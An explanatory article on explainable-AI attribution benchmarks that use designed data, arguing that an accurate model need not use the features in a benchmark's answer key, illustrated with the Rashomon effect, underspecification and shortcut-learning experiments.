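# What a model trained on designed data actually uses, and what this means for attribution benchmarks

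## Attribution methods and benchmarks built on designed data

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining single outputs of a machine-learning model. It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make such models understandable to the people who build or depend on them. A neural network that labels a photograph "cat" outputs no explanation, and nobody can find one by reading its millions of weights. An attribution method takes the trained model and one input, and scores each feature of that input (each pixel, word, table column or graph edge) for its part in the output. An input with D features gets D scores. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture.

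The simplest method, the gradient, scores each feature by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature. Integrated gradients averages these derivatives along a straight line from a neutral reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies each average by the difference between the feature's actual and reference values. Occlusion sets a feature to zero, or covers a patch of the image, and measures how much the output changes. LIME runs the model on many perturbed copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results, using its coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, averaging the change in output when a feature is added to different groups of the other features. GradCAM, a method for convolutional image networks, weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients, adds them up and enlarges the coarse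 result to the size of the image.

These methods can disagree about the same model and the same input. For example, a model with one feature x might output x up to x = 1 and 1 for every larger x. At x = 3 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x doesn't change the output, while occlusion and integrated gradients, both measured from zero, give 1. Such conflicts are common in large networks and are known as the disagreement problem. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) treat the problem as a reason to doubt how far attributions can be trusted.

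### Why natural data give no answer key

One could choose between conflicting attributions by comparing them with a list of the features that the trained model uses. Nobody has such a list for a model trained on natural data, and attribution methods are meant to find those features.

Human judgement is a poor way to evaluate attribution maps. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) point out in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* that a map highlighting a cat's ears and nose looks right, but does not prove that the network used them to decide. People can just as easily reject a correct map. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, imagine a set of X-ray images in which every scan with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on these scans will learn the cross, and a user who sees a heatmap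 centred on it will call the heatmap bad, although it correctly shows what the model used. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) makes the general point that several explanations could each account for good predictions on a real task, but the model's predictions rest on only one of them.

Some researchers test attribution methods without ground truth by deleting the features a method highlights and measuring how far the model's output drops. This can rank methods, but Mamalakis and colleagues object that it cannot show that the top-ranked method found the most important features, since even the best method tested may miss them. Deleting a pixel also means replacing it with some other value, so the model must respond to an image unlike any in its training data.

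### The benchmark procedure

Designed data offer a way around this problem. Someone who generates data by a rule knows which features determine the label and can write the answer key before training begins. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) applies this idea to realistically rendered images, and its benchmark illustrates the procedure well.

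They started with CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. Each scene has questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the model picks one of 28 answers. Because the surface is the same in every scene, the background carries no information about the answer.

The next step is to mark the relevant features with a ground-truth mask, the set of positions that the benchmark counts as the correct attribution. The rendering program can produce this mask because it has the location of each object. For 39,761 simple questions, the mask covers the one object that the question is about. For another 100,000 questions, which involve counting, comparing or spatial relations, Arras and colleagues concede that there is no unique way to define the relevant objects, so the ground truth depends partly on judgement. They offer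 several masks, from a narrow one with only the objects that the question singles out to a wide one with every object involved at any stage of working out the answer.

The benchmark's makers then train a model on data of the same kind. Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network on 70,000 images and about 700,000 questions. High accuracy matters because a model that makes almost no errors is assumed to have found the rule behind the data. After training, the makers run each attribution method on new inputs and score its output against the mask. Arras and colleagues compared ten methods on 10,000 new images. A colour image yields three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, so they tried ten ways of merging the three into one and reported whichever worked best for each method.

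### How the scores work

Suppose a mask covers 100 pixels. A method highlights the 80 pixels that score above a cut-off, and 60 of them lie inside the mask. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the mask, which is 60/80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the mask that the method highlights, which is 60/100 = 0.60. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), about 0.67 here, and is high only when both are high. Some benchmarks instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pixels in both the highlighted area and the mask by the number in either, giving 60/120 = 0.50.

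A cut-off discards how strongly the method scored each pixel. Arras and colleagues therefore introduced relevance mass accuracy, the sum of the scores inside the mask divided by the sum of all scores in the image. They also define relevance rank accuracy, the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) similarly extend precision and recall to continuous scores in *AttributionLab*. Their precision is Σ|a_j·g_j| / Σ|a_j| and their recall is Σ|a_j·g_j| / Σ|g_j|, where a_j is the score of feature j and g_j is 1 if the feature is inside the mask and 0 otherwise. When no score is negative, this precision equals relevance mass accuracy.

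Arras and colleagues note that a trained classifier may rely on only part of an object, and they prefer mass accuracy because it does not require the heatmap to fill the object's outline. A method that puts all its attribution on one corner of a cube scores 1 for mass accuracy but very low for recall. However, any attribution outside the mask lowers mass accuracy, and attribution high enough to rank among the top K also lowers rank accuracy, even if the model used those pixels.

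### The hidden premise

These formulas compare an attribution with a mask that comes from the data, and none of them includes the model. The comparison tests the attribution method only if the trained model uses the features in the mask. Zhang and colleagues state the assumption that the model learns to use "all and only these designed features", but nothing guarantees this. The model may ignore some of what the mask marks, or it may use something outside the mask, such as a shortcut (a predictive feature that it uses in place of the intended one).

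The systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls testing attribution methods on designed data a "Controlled Synthetic Data Check" and requires that it be reasonable to assume the model has learned the intended reasoning. A later review, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), accepts such benchmarks as tests of fidelity when the data encode exactly one rationale for the label.

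Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ground truth. One is the set of features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. The other is the set of features that drive the trained model's output, even if they are spurious or undesirable. The benchmark procedure measures agreement with the features that determine the label, but an attribution is faithful when it agrees with the features that drive the model's output, whether or not people find the result sensible.

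A model may not use the features that determine the label, as an example in *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) shows. A dataset has four features, A, B, C and D, and the label depends only on A and B. But A correlates with C, and B with D, so a model can base its predictions on C and D and still be very accurate. An attribution method that correctly reports C and D will then score badly against an answer key that lists A and B. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) reports a similar mismatch in a trained network, whose decision plane disagrees with the importance scores built into its synthetic training data.

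### What it means for a model to use a feature

The second ground truth must be defined in terms of the model rather than the label. A model uses a feature if changing the feature, alone or together with others, changes the model's output on the inputs considered. "Output" means the model's scores or probabilities, so if changing a feature moves the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.7, the model uses that feature even though the predicted label stays the same.

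The words "together with others" cover cases where one feature backs up another. For example, a network might report a defect whenever it detects at least one of two marks. If an image contains both, erasing either one leaves the output unchanged but erasing both reverses it, so the network uses both marks. A feature counts only if leaving it alone would have changed the result of the joint change, which excludes pixels that merely happen to change at the same time. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give a simple formula for a component's importance, the output on the full input minus the output with that component altered. Because the formula alters one component at a time, it would assign zero to each of the two marks.

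Whether a network uses a feature also depends on the input. A network may respond to colour when shapes are hard to tell apart and ignore it when they are clear. Zhang and colleagues address this by setting their networks' weights by hand so that adding or removing any marked pixel is certain to change the output, which is not guaranteed when a network learns its weights.

### Benchmarks that rest on the premise

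The practice is widespread. *Unifying VXAI* lists 119 works that score explanations against a ground truth attached to the dataset, 50 of them under synthetic data. Baer (2026) calls placing class-specific features at known positions a common workaround in time series research. Each study had been writing its own code for this, and Baer's package, *xaitimesynth*, now supplies that code along with the mass and rank measures.

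Of the older benchmarks, the one by Mamalakis and colleagues is the most explicit about when its answer key is fair to use. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, and computed a climate variable from every map as a sum of local contributions, F(X) = C₁(X₁) + … + C₄₅₈(X₄₅₈). Each Cᵢ is a piecewise linear function that equals zero at zero, so its value is the true contribution of grid point i, which serves as the answer key. Mamalakis and colleagues used such a large sample so that the network would approximate F very closely, and wrote that the key is fair to use only under this condition. The trained network explained slightly more than 99 per cent of the variance in the test data. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) applies the same reasoning to an image classifier with slightly more than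 99 per cent accuracy. At that accuracy, it argues, any deviation from the key should come mostly from the attribution method and less from poor training.

One comparison in the climate benchmark shows how much the condition matters. Multiplying each input by its gradient gave attributions that correlated with the key at about 0.8 on average for the neural network. For an ordinary linear regression, which explained 65 per cent of the variance, the same method reached about 0.55. In a linear model, coefficient times input is exactly what a feature contributes relative to zero, so the method made no error there and the whole shortfall comes from the model. The neural network's shortfall is smaller, but we can't tell from the score how much of it comes from the method and how much from the model. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that some discrepancy between network and function always remains.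 Because neighbouring grid points in their maps rise and fall together, a network can put weight on one instead of the other with little loss of accuracy.

OpenXAI, a software library for comparing attribution methods on tabular data, includes synthetic data that is meant to keep models from relying on correlated stand-ins for the features that determine the label. Agarwal and colleagues draw the data points from well-separated clusters, and all features are independent within each cluster. For each cluster, a random mask selects which features influence the label, and random weights set how much. They argue that any accurate model will then use the features in the answer key, and they offer a theorem to that effect. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar concern about graphs, that a trained network may capture one of several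 rationales or an entirely different one. The paper claims that its data generator avoids this problem. When a graph has several valid keys, the attribution is scored against each and the best result is kept, which helps if the model follows one of those keys.

The premise is still used in 2026, and not always with models whose accuracy is near 100 per cent. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains one network on each of its synthetic tables and computes the key from the function that generated the labels. It scores attributions only on test points that the network classifies correctly, about 921, 851 and 840 out of 1,000 on its three kinds of data.

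In a paper from May, Domeniconi and colleagues give a more careful defence. They wanted to find out which scores for evaluating class activation maps, the family that includes GradCAM, can be trusted on natural images, where there is no answer key. They drew circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, onto crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with random colour, size, rotation and position. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not occur in training, so a background cannot predict the class. Since their four networks also reach around 99 per cent test accuracy, they conclude that one can "reasonably assume" that the regions behind the decision match the mask.

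High accuracy on new scenery is good evidence that the network uses only the shape, since a network that relied on the scenery would do badly, but it is much weaker evidence that the network uses all of the shape. Zhang and colleagues had asked whether a network trained to tell squares from circles uses the entire square, its straight sides or only its corners, and accuracy of 99 per cent is compatible with each. Domeniconi and colleagues do have a second check, on FunnyBirds, a set of rendered birds whose reference values draw on how the model's output changes when parts of the bird are removed. Their new score, ARCC, tracked the reference values best on their own shapes, but on FunnyBirds it was statistically indistinguishable from an older score, ROAD.

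Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, takes the key from the rules that generated the data. IMEX is a method for tabular data that removes a feature and measures how much the prediction changes. Massi compares it with an earlier method, INVASE, on three synthetic datasets about shops and petrol stations. The key assigns a feature 1 if the rules connect it to the target and 0 otherwise. Massi uses this key because it is explicit and reproducible, and nobody has to infer or approximate it. He also reports how well the underlying model, a set of boosted decision trees, predicts each target, because he considers explanations of a poor model to be of little use. The share of variance explained ranges from 0.56 to above 0.99.

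All of this establishes the key as a description of the data, but the trees need not use every feature it marks as relevant. In the first dataset, one target is the amount a customer spends on promotions. The key marks household size, number of purchases and total spend as relevant, and time per purchase as irrelevant. Yet time per purchase correlates with the target at 0.77, more strongly than the number of purchases does (−0.62). Household size correlates with it at 0.98, so a linear fit on household size alone would explain about 96 per cent of the variance, as much as the trees explain with every column available. Massi treats it as an advantage of IMEX that it recovers all three relevant features, while INVASE recovers only total spend. But trees that relied on household size alone would predict just as well, and an attribution method that correctly reported this would miss two of the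 three features in the key.

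## Why high accuracy leaves the used features undetermined

Massi's trees could have predicted promotional spending from household size alone because the columns of his table are closely correlated. The features a model uses are similarly undetermined whenever accuracy is the only evidence about it. Accuracy is an average over inputs from the data distribution, so it depends only on the model's outputs on the support, the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. Two models that agree on the whole support have the same accuracy on every test set from that distribution, even if they respond very differently to other inputs. But testing whether a model uses a feature requires changing the feature and observing the output, and the changed input often lies outside the support.

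### Two features that always agree

The smallest example has two binary features, x₁ and x₂, which both always equal the label. The support then contains only two inputs: (0, 0), with label 0, and (1, 1), with label 1. Consider the models

f(x₁, x₂) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

for all values of w between 0 and 1. At (0, 0) the output is 0 whatever w is, and at (1, 1) it is w + (1 − w) = 1, so every one of these models is perfect. Yet the model with w = 1 ignores x₂, the model with w = 0 ignores x₁, and those in between use both. They differ only where the two features disagree: the output is w at (1, 0) and 1 − w at (0, 1). Neither input occurs in the data, so no amount of ordinary testing can reveal w.

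The gradient of the output is w for x₁ and 1 − w for x₂, so the correct gradient attribution can be anything from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A mask that marks both features is wrong when w is 0 or 1 and correct for every value in between. However, at w = 0.99 it marks x₁ and x₂ equally, even though x₂ supplies only a hundredth of the output.

Models other than weighted sums can also be perfectly accurate. If the output has to be 0 or 1, there are four such models: copy x₁, copy x₂, output 1 only when both features are 1, or output 1 when at least one of them is. The last two models use both features, but occluding a single feature at (1, 1) changes the third model's output and not the fourth's.

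Retraining without a feature doesn't show whether the original model used it either, only how well a new model can do without it. Some researchers test an attribution by deleting the highlighted features from the data, training a new model and checking whether accuracy falls. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the original model used x₁ and the new one reaches the same accuracy with x₂, this test rejects a correct attribution to x₁.

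### Three departures from the design

An accurate model can use fewer features than the designer's mask marks, use unmarked features that leak the label, or use only part of a marked feature.

If the mask marks x₁ and x₂, the model with w = 1 uses fewer features than the mask marks. Zhang and colleagues showed this with images that had relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. Their network reached 100 per cent training accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

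If the mask marks only x₁, x₂ is a leak, and any model with w below 1 uses it. Zhou and colleagues found a leak in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, in which the background matched the label perfectly. Only the background counted as a correct attribution in that benchmark. But a model trained on these images was accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone or both, so the data did not justify excluding the animal.

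A model can infer an image's label from an empty region. Zhou and colleagues imagine a dataset in which positive images carry a watermark at the top edge and negative images carry one at the bottom. A model could classify an image as negative because its top edge has no watermark. Scoring attributions against a mask that covers only the bottom watermark would then count a correct attribution to the top edge as an error.

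Zhang and colleagues' example of a partly used feature, the corners of a square, is the two-feature case with many more redundant features. In a dataset of squares and circles, a square's corners always appear with its sides, so a network can identify the shape from either. Suppose the square measures 40 by 40 pixels and the network responds only to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in each corner. The network uses 100 of the 1,600 pixels in the mask, about 6 per cent, and can still classify every image correctly. It can also use pixels outside the mask, because a corner detector compares pixels on both sides of the outline. Such a network uses only part of the square and some of the unmarked background.

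### Slack without redundancy

Even if a designer removes redundancy by making the features independent, the features a model uses can still differ from those in the mask when its accuracy is slightly below 100 per cent. For example, a dataset might have six independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a label that equals x₁ except that it flips when the other five are all 1. The mask includes all six because each can affect the label. Changing x₁ always changes the label, and changing any of the other five changes it when the remaining four are 1. But the five are all 1 in only one case out of 2⁵ = 32, so a model that uses only x₁ is right 31 times out of 32, or 96.9 per cent, while ignoring five of the six features in the mask.

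Another model might flip x₁ whenever x₂, x₃, x₄ and x₅ are all 1, regardless of x₆. It is wrong when those four are 1 and x₆ is 0, which is also one case in 32. The two models therefore have the same accuracy, but the first uses one feature and the second uses five, even though no feature carries information about another. Adding features to the rule makes the problem worse. With seven features besides x₁, the model that uses only x₁ scores 127/128, or 99.2 per cent, which is about the accuracy that Domeniconi and colleagues took as a reason to trust their masks.

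How much a model's accuracy shows about which features it uses depends on the rule. For each feature, one can calculate the best accuracy that any model could reach without it. A model whose true accuracy exceeds that ceiling must use the feature. In the six-feature example, the ceiling is 50 per cent without x₁ and 31/32 without any one of the others. A model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent must therefore use x₁ but need not use any of the others, while a model above 31/32 must use all six.

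Under other rules, accuracy can show which features a model uses. If the label records whether the number of 1s among the six features is odd, a model that uses only five of them can do no better than chance, so any accuracy above 50 per cent proves that it uses all six. When features are redundant, a model can reach 100 per cent without using all of them, so no accuracy can prove that it uses a particular one. Some designers randomise labels to limit the accuracy a model can reach from the original features.

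### When every combination occurs

A model must use every relevant feature if every combination of feature values occurs with positive probability and the model classifies all of them correctly. Its classification of each combination is then fixed. For any relevant feature, there are two combinations that differ only in that feature and have different labels. The model classifies both correctly, so changing the feature changes its output. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace much of the ambiguity in trained models to a failure of the first condition, which writers on causal inference call positivity.

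The same condition matters in the search for the smallest set of features that allows optimal classification. Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007) explain that this search is in general intractable even with unlimited data, because some distributions require testing every subset of features. They prove that for strictly positive distributions, in which every combination of feature values has positive probability, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of features.

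Even when a model correctly classifies every input in a full grid, its scores may depend on an irrelevant feature. That dependence counts as use even if it never changes a predicted label.

High accuracy also leaves the gradients undetermined, because they depend on the function's values near a grid point, not just at it. For example, x and 3x² − 2x³ both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but at x = 1 the first has gradient 1 and the second has gradient 0.

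Accuracy on the grid does not constrain the model's output between grid points. For example, if the label is x₁ and x₂ is irrelevant, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂(1 − x₂) is correct at every grid point, because the second term is 0 whenever x₂ is 0 or 1. But at (1, 1) its gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Occlusion and integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, both give x₂ a score of 0. The gradient correctly describes the function near that point, but a benchmark that marks only x₁ as relevant would count it as wrong.

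In practice, an image dataset cannot cover every combination of pixel values. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, and any dataset of drawn shapes contains only a tiny fraction of them. Some benchmark makers combine every shape with every colour, size and position, but the pixels that form a square still appear together.

### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians knew of this freedom long before attribution benchmarks existed. Breiman (2001) observed in *Statistical Modeling* that a class of functions often contains many different members with about the same minimum error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident.

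Breiman's simplest example is a linear regression limited to five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. He illustrated this with three equations containing 14 variables in total, only one of which appears in more than one equation. He also reported that removing a random 2 to 3 per cent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data from different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He gave no further details, so the experiment shows that a network can reach different solutions with about equal error, but not how much those solutions differed in the features they used.

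Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made Breiman's idea measurable. They define a Rashomon set as all models in a chosen class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. A model's reliance on a feature is the ratio of its expected loss with that feature scrambled to its ordinary expected loss. Scrambling takes the feature's values from an unrelated example, which keeps their distribution but destroys their connection to the label. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest ratio in the Rashomon set.

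In the six-feature example, both of the imperfect models above have an error rate of 1/32. Scrambling x₂ doesn't change the error rate of the model that reads only x₁, so that model's reliance on x₂ is 1. For the model that reads five features, scrambling x₂ doubles the error rate to 1/16, so its reliance is 2. The range for x₂ among equally accurate models therefore runs at least from 1 to 2. A benchmark maker might want to know this range before writing a mask, but Fisher and colleagues could compute it only for fairly simple classes of model and left neural networks as an open problem.

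A demonstration on designed data comes from Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*. They generated a target from the formula y = sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) plus noise, and added a third feature, x₃, that is not in the formula. Each pair of features has a correlation of 0.9. They then fitted four models, all of which explain 72.9 per cent of the variance on a separate test set. An answer key based on the formula would mark x₁ and x₂. How the models respond to each feature is quite another matter:

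| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (not in the formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Strongest | Less than a third of x₁'s coefficient | Small negative coefficient, not statistically significant |
| Decision tree | Only feature used | Not used | Not used |
| Random forest | Twice as important as each of the others | Positive effect | Positive effect |
| Neural network | As important as x₂ | As important as x₁ | Effect changes direction |

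The tree uses only part of what the key marks, and the forest uses something the key does not mark. But Biecek and colleagues engineered this outcome by choosing a formula to suit the quirks of each type of model, limiting the tree to a depth of three, and adjusting random seeds and settings until the performance figures matched. Their quartet proves that such sets of models exist on data with a known rule. It does not show how often ordinary training produces them.

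*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the Rashomon effect to noise in the world, which makes a larger fraction of models look about equally good. It also argues that a large set of good models is likely to include simple ones. Noise cannot fully explain the effect in designed data, because the two-feature example has no noise and infinitely many models still fit it perfectly.

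### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues extended the argument to the procedures used to train modern models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with similar error on held-out data from the training distribution. A model with the intended behaviour is then as accurate as the others, but nothing in the training procedure selects it. They distinguish this from cases in which the most accurate model has to use an undesirable feature, and give the example of a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph did not contain, so a model that ignored the ink would be less accurate.

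One demonstration by D'Amour and colleagues resembles a benchmark on designed data, because they generated the data from the same model they then fitted. They used a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow roughly exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a rate of 0.2. D'Amour and colleagues show two such solutions that fit the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. The starting value of D determined which solution the fitting procedure found.

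D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem with redundant features in real genetic data. Many genetic variants are so correlated that researchers keep one representative of each cluster. They built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure using different representatives. All performed similarly on British test subjects, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

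Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, differed only in the random seed used in training. Their mean accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do better. These results establish that the trained networks behave differently, but accuracy on distorted photographs doesn't identify the features responsible.

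The language experiment by D'Amour and colleagues comes closer to measuring use, because it changes a single word and records the effect on the output. They trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to decide which noun a pronoun refers to. The versions differed only in their random seeds, and all had an accuracy between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. In each test sentence, one candidate noun was an occupation, and the rest of the sentence was enough to determine the answer without the pronoun's gender. They measured how much the pronoun's gender shifted each model towards choosing the occupation, and compared these shifts with the share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, so models with nearly equal accuracy relied on a gender stereotype to quite different degrees.

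### Attributions across equally accurate models

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of disagreement between equally accurate models. In predictive multiplicity, the models classify the same input differently. In decision-basis multiplicity, they give the same answer but use different features, which undermines a benchmark's answer key. The paper measures decision-basis multiplicity by comparing the features that an attribution method ranks highest in each model. This is reasonable if one trusts the method, but it cannot provide independent ground truth for testing attribution methods.

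*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) avoids part of this difficulty. It studies policies, which choose a series of actions in an environment. Formal verification confirmed that the policies behaved identically throughout the environment, which a test set could only suggest. Attribution methods still gave different results for them, and the policies behaved differently when the environment changed. This difference in behaviour shows that the policies differed internally and that the disagreement between attributions was not just an artefact of the methods.

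This variety is a serious problem for people who want to learn about the world from a model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set", and that another training run could yield an equally good model with different internals. In an attribution benchmark, describing that one member is the task, but the benchmark's mask is a problem because it stays the same whichever member training returns.

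Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) generalize this difficulty in *The Attribution Impossibility*. Suppose that exchanging features j and k leaves the joint distribution of inputs and labels unchanged. For any model f that relies more on j than on k, let f′ be the model that swaps the two values and then applies f. Because the swap preserves the distribution, f′ has the same expected loss as f, but the attributions for j and k are exchanged. In the two-feature example, the swap turns the model with weight w into the one with weight 1 − w.

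They conclude that no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Even without completeness, a benchmark ranking written before training cannot be faithful to both f and f′, because faithfulness to f requires j to rank above k and faithfulness to f′ requires the opposite.

The three independent researchers checked their theorems with the proof assistant Lean, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that real training satisfies those assumptions. The researchers argue that a random training procedure with no built-in preference between two interchangeable features will favour each half the time, though they concede that one step is informal. For neural networks, they claim the result only where training produces a dominant feature in each correlated group.

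How unequally a model relies on two correlated features varies greatly with the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, which are built one after another to correct earlier errors, their idealised formula predicts that the dominant feature receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of its partner, where ρ is the correlation between them. This ratio is 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. In their simulations, which counted how often the trees split on each feature, it was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three, and they advise reading the formula as an order of magnitude. In a random forest, whose trees train independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, keeps only one feature from each correlated group in their analysis. A mask that marks two interchangeable features would therefore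 describe a large forest well but be wrong about the Lasso model, even if both models predicted equally well.

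## What networks learn when several features predict the label

A model can be accurate without using every feature that its designer made relevant. To find out whether trained networks ignore such features, researchers train them on data in which several features predict the label, then test them on inputs in which those features disagree. The networks often rely on only one feature. When it isn't the one the designer intended, researchers call this shortcut learning.

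*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network learned to tell them apart and did well on new images with the same layout. Its accuracy fell to chance on images in which location no longer predicted shape, because it had learned to use the object's location instead of its shape.

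A network could label the training images correctly using at least three features of the object, namely its shape, its location, or its number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three also predict the label in an ordinary test set, so accuracy there cannot show which one the network uses. Moving the objects shows whether a network relies on location, and randomising their size would show whether it counts pixels.

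An attribution benchmark built on these images would probably mark the pixels of the star or moon. But a network that classifies by location can also respond to the empty corners, as in Zhou and colleagues' watermark example, and the benchmark's mask would miss them. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network can't use this shortcut because it applies the same detectors at every position.

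### Cues that predict the label equally well

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) asked which feature a network uses when several predict the label equally well. They added colour to a collection of simple shapes drawn on a black background. Each image had four cues (colour, shape, scale and orientation), each with three possible values. In the training set, each value of a cue always appeared with the same values of the other cues, so one class might contain only small red squares at a single angle. Any one cue was therefore enough to classify every training image.

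The test images contained all 3⁴ = 81 combinations of cue values, only three of which appear in the training set. Scimeca and colleagues scored the same predictions four times, once against each cue. For example, the accuracy for colour is the share of test images for which the network outputs the class that goes with the image's colour. A network that follows colour perfectly scores 100 per cent for colour and 33.3 per cent for each other cue, because each other cue agrees with colour in a third of the combinations.

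Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20), and a vision transformer, which applies the architecture used in language models to images. Colour scored near 100 per cent in all three. In the fully connected network and the transformer, every other cue scored 33.3 per cent, so colour alone determined the predicted class. ResNet20 also used scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking hardly varied across ten random initialisations. When they removed colour as a cue, scale took its place.

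They repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of the three accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training. This suggests that the photographs contained another predictive cue that nobody had labelled, and that an answer key listing only the three known cues would have been incomplete.

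### Why colour wins

Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by how common each kind of solution is among the possible weights of a network. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Earlier theoretical work had found that the probability of a random setting computing a function f is at most about

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, and a and b are constants. If a = 1, a function that takes ten more bits to describe has a bound 1,024 times lower. A network would then be more likely to end up with a simple rule such as "go by colour" because far more settings of the weights produce it.

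Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed exactly, so it was estimated for each cue as the size of the smallest version of ResNet20 that could memorise the cue's labels with less than 1 per cent error. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. ResNet20 had picked up the cues in this same order.

The bound is only an upper limit, and it applies to weights drawn at random, whereas training adjusts weights step by step. Scimeca and colleagues tested training more directly in a second experiment. They first trained networks to follow one chosen cue, using all combinations labelled by that cue. They then added random changes to the weights and retrained the networks on the original data, in which all four cues agree. Networks that followed colour still did so after large changes. Networks that followed shape, scale or orientation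 gradually switched to colour as the changes grew, and those that followed orientation switched most easily. Networks that followed shape withstood larger changes than those that followed scale, although ResNet20 had used scale more than shape. The abundance of solutions therefore explains colour's dominance better than it explains the order of scale and shape.

### Making the easy cue unreliable

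An earlier experiment shows that a network can start using a cue it had not been using if another cue becomes less reliable. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, drew black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels in three classes. Either of two cues was enough to identify the class. One was a pattern of 27 scattered pixels, spread evenly in the first class, gathered in the centre in the second and in a corner in the third. The other was a code of three symbols, also 27 pixels in total: one plus sign and two crosses, two plus signs and one cross, or three plus signs.

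They trained separate networks on four sets of images: with both cues, with symbols only, with patterns only, and with both cues but a false pattern in 23 per cent of images. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs for networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent.

| Training images | Tested on both cues | Tested on symbols only | Tested on patterns only |
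|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97.5% | 33.3% | 96.2% |
| Symbols only | 67.9% | 100% | 38.7% |
| Patterns only | 79.2% | 33.5% | 99.3% |
| Both cues, 23% of patterns false | 96.3% | 85.0% | 77.4% |

The network trained on both cues could not classify symbols at all. The same kind of network reached 100 per cent accuracy when it had only symbols to learn from, so it had enough capacity to learn them. But learning the symbols took 849 passes through the data on average, compared with 95 for the patterns. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that training settles on the solution it can reach in fewer steps. When false patterns made that solution less accurate, the network learned both cues.

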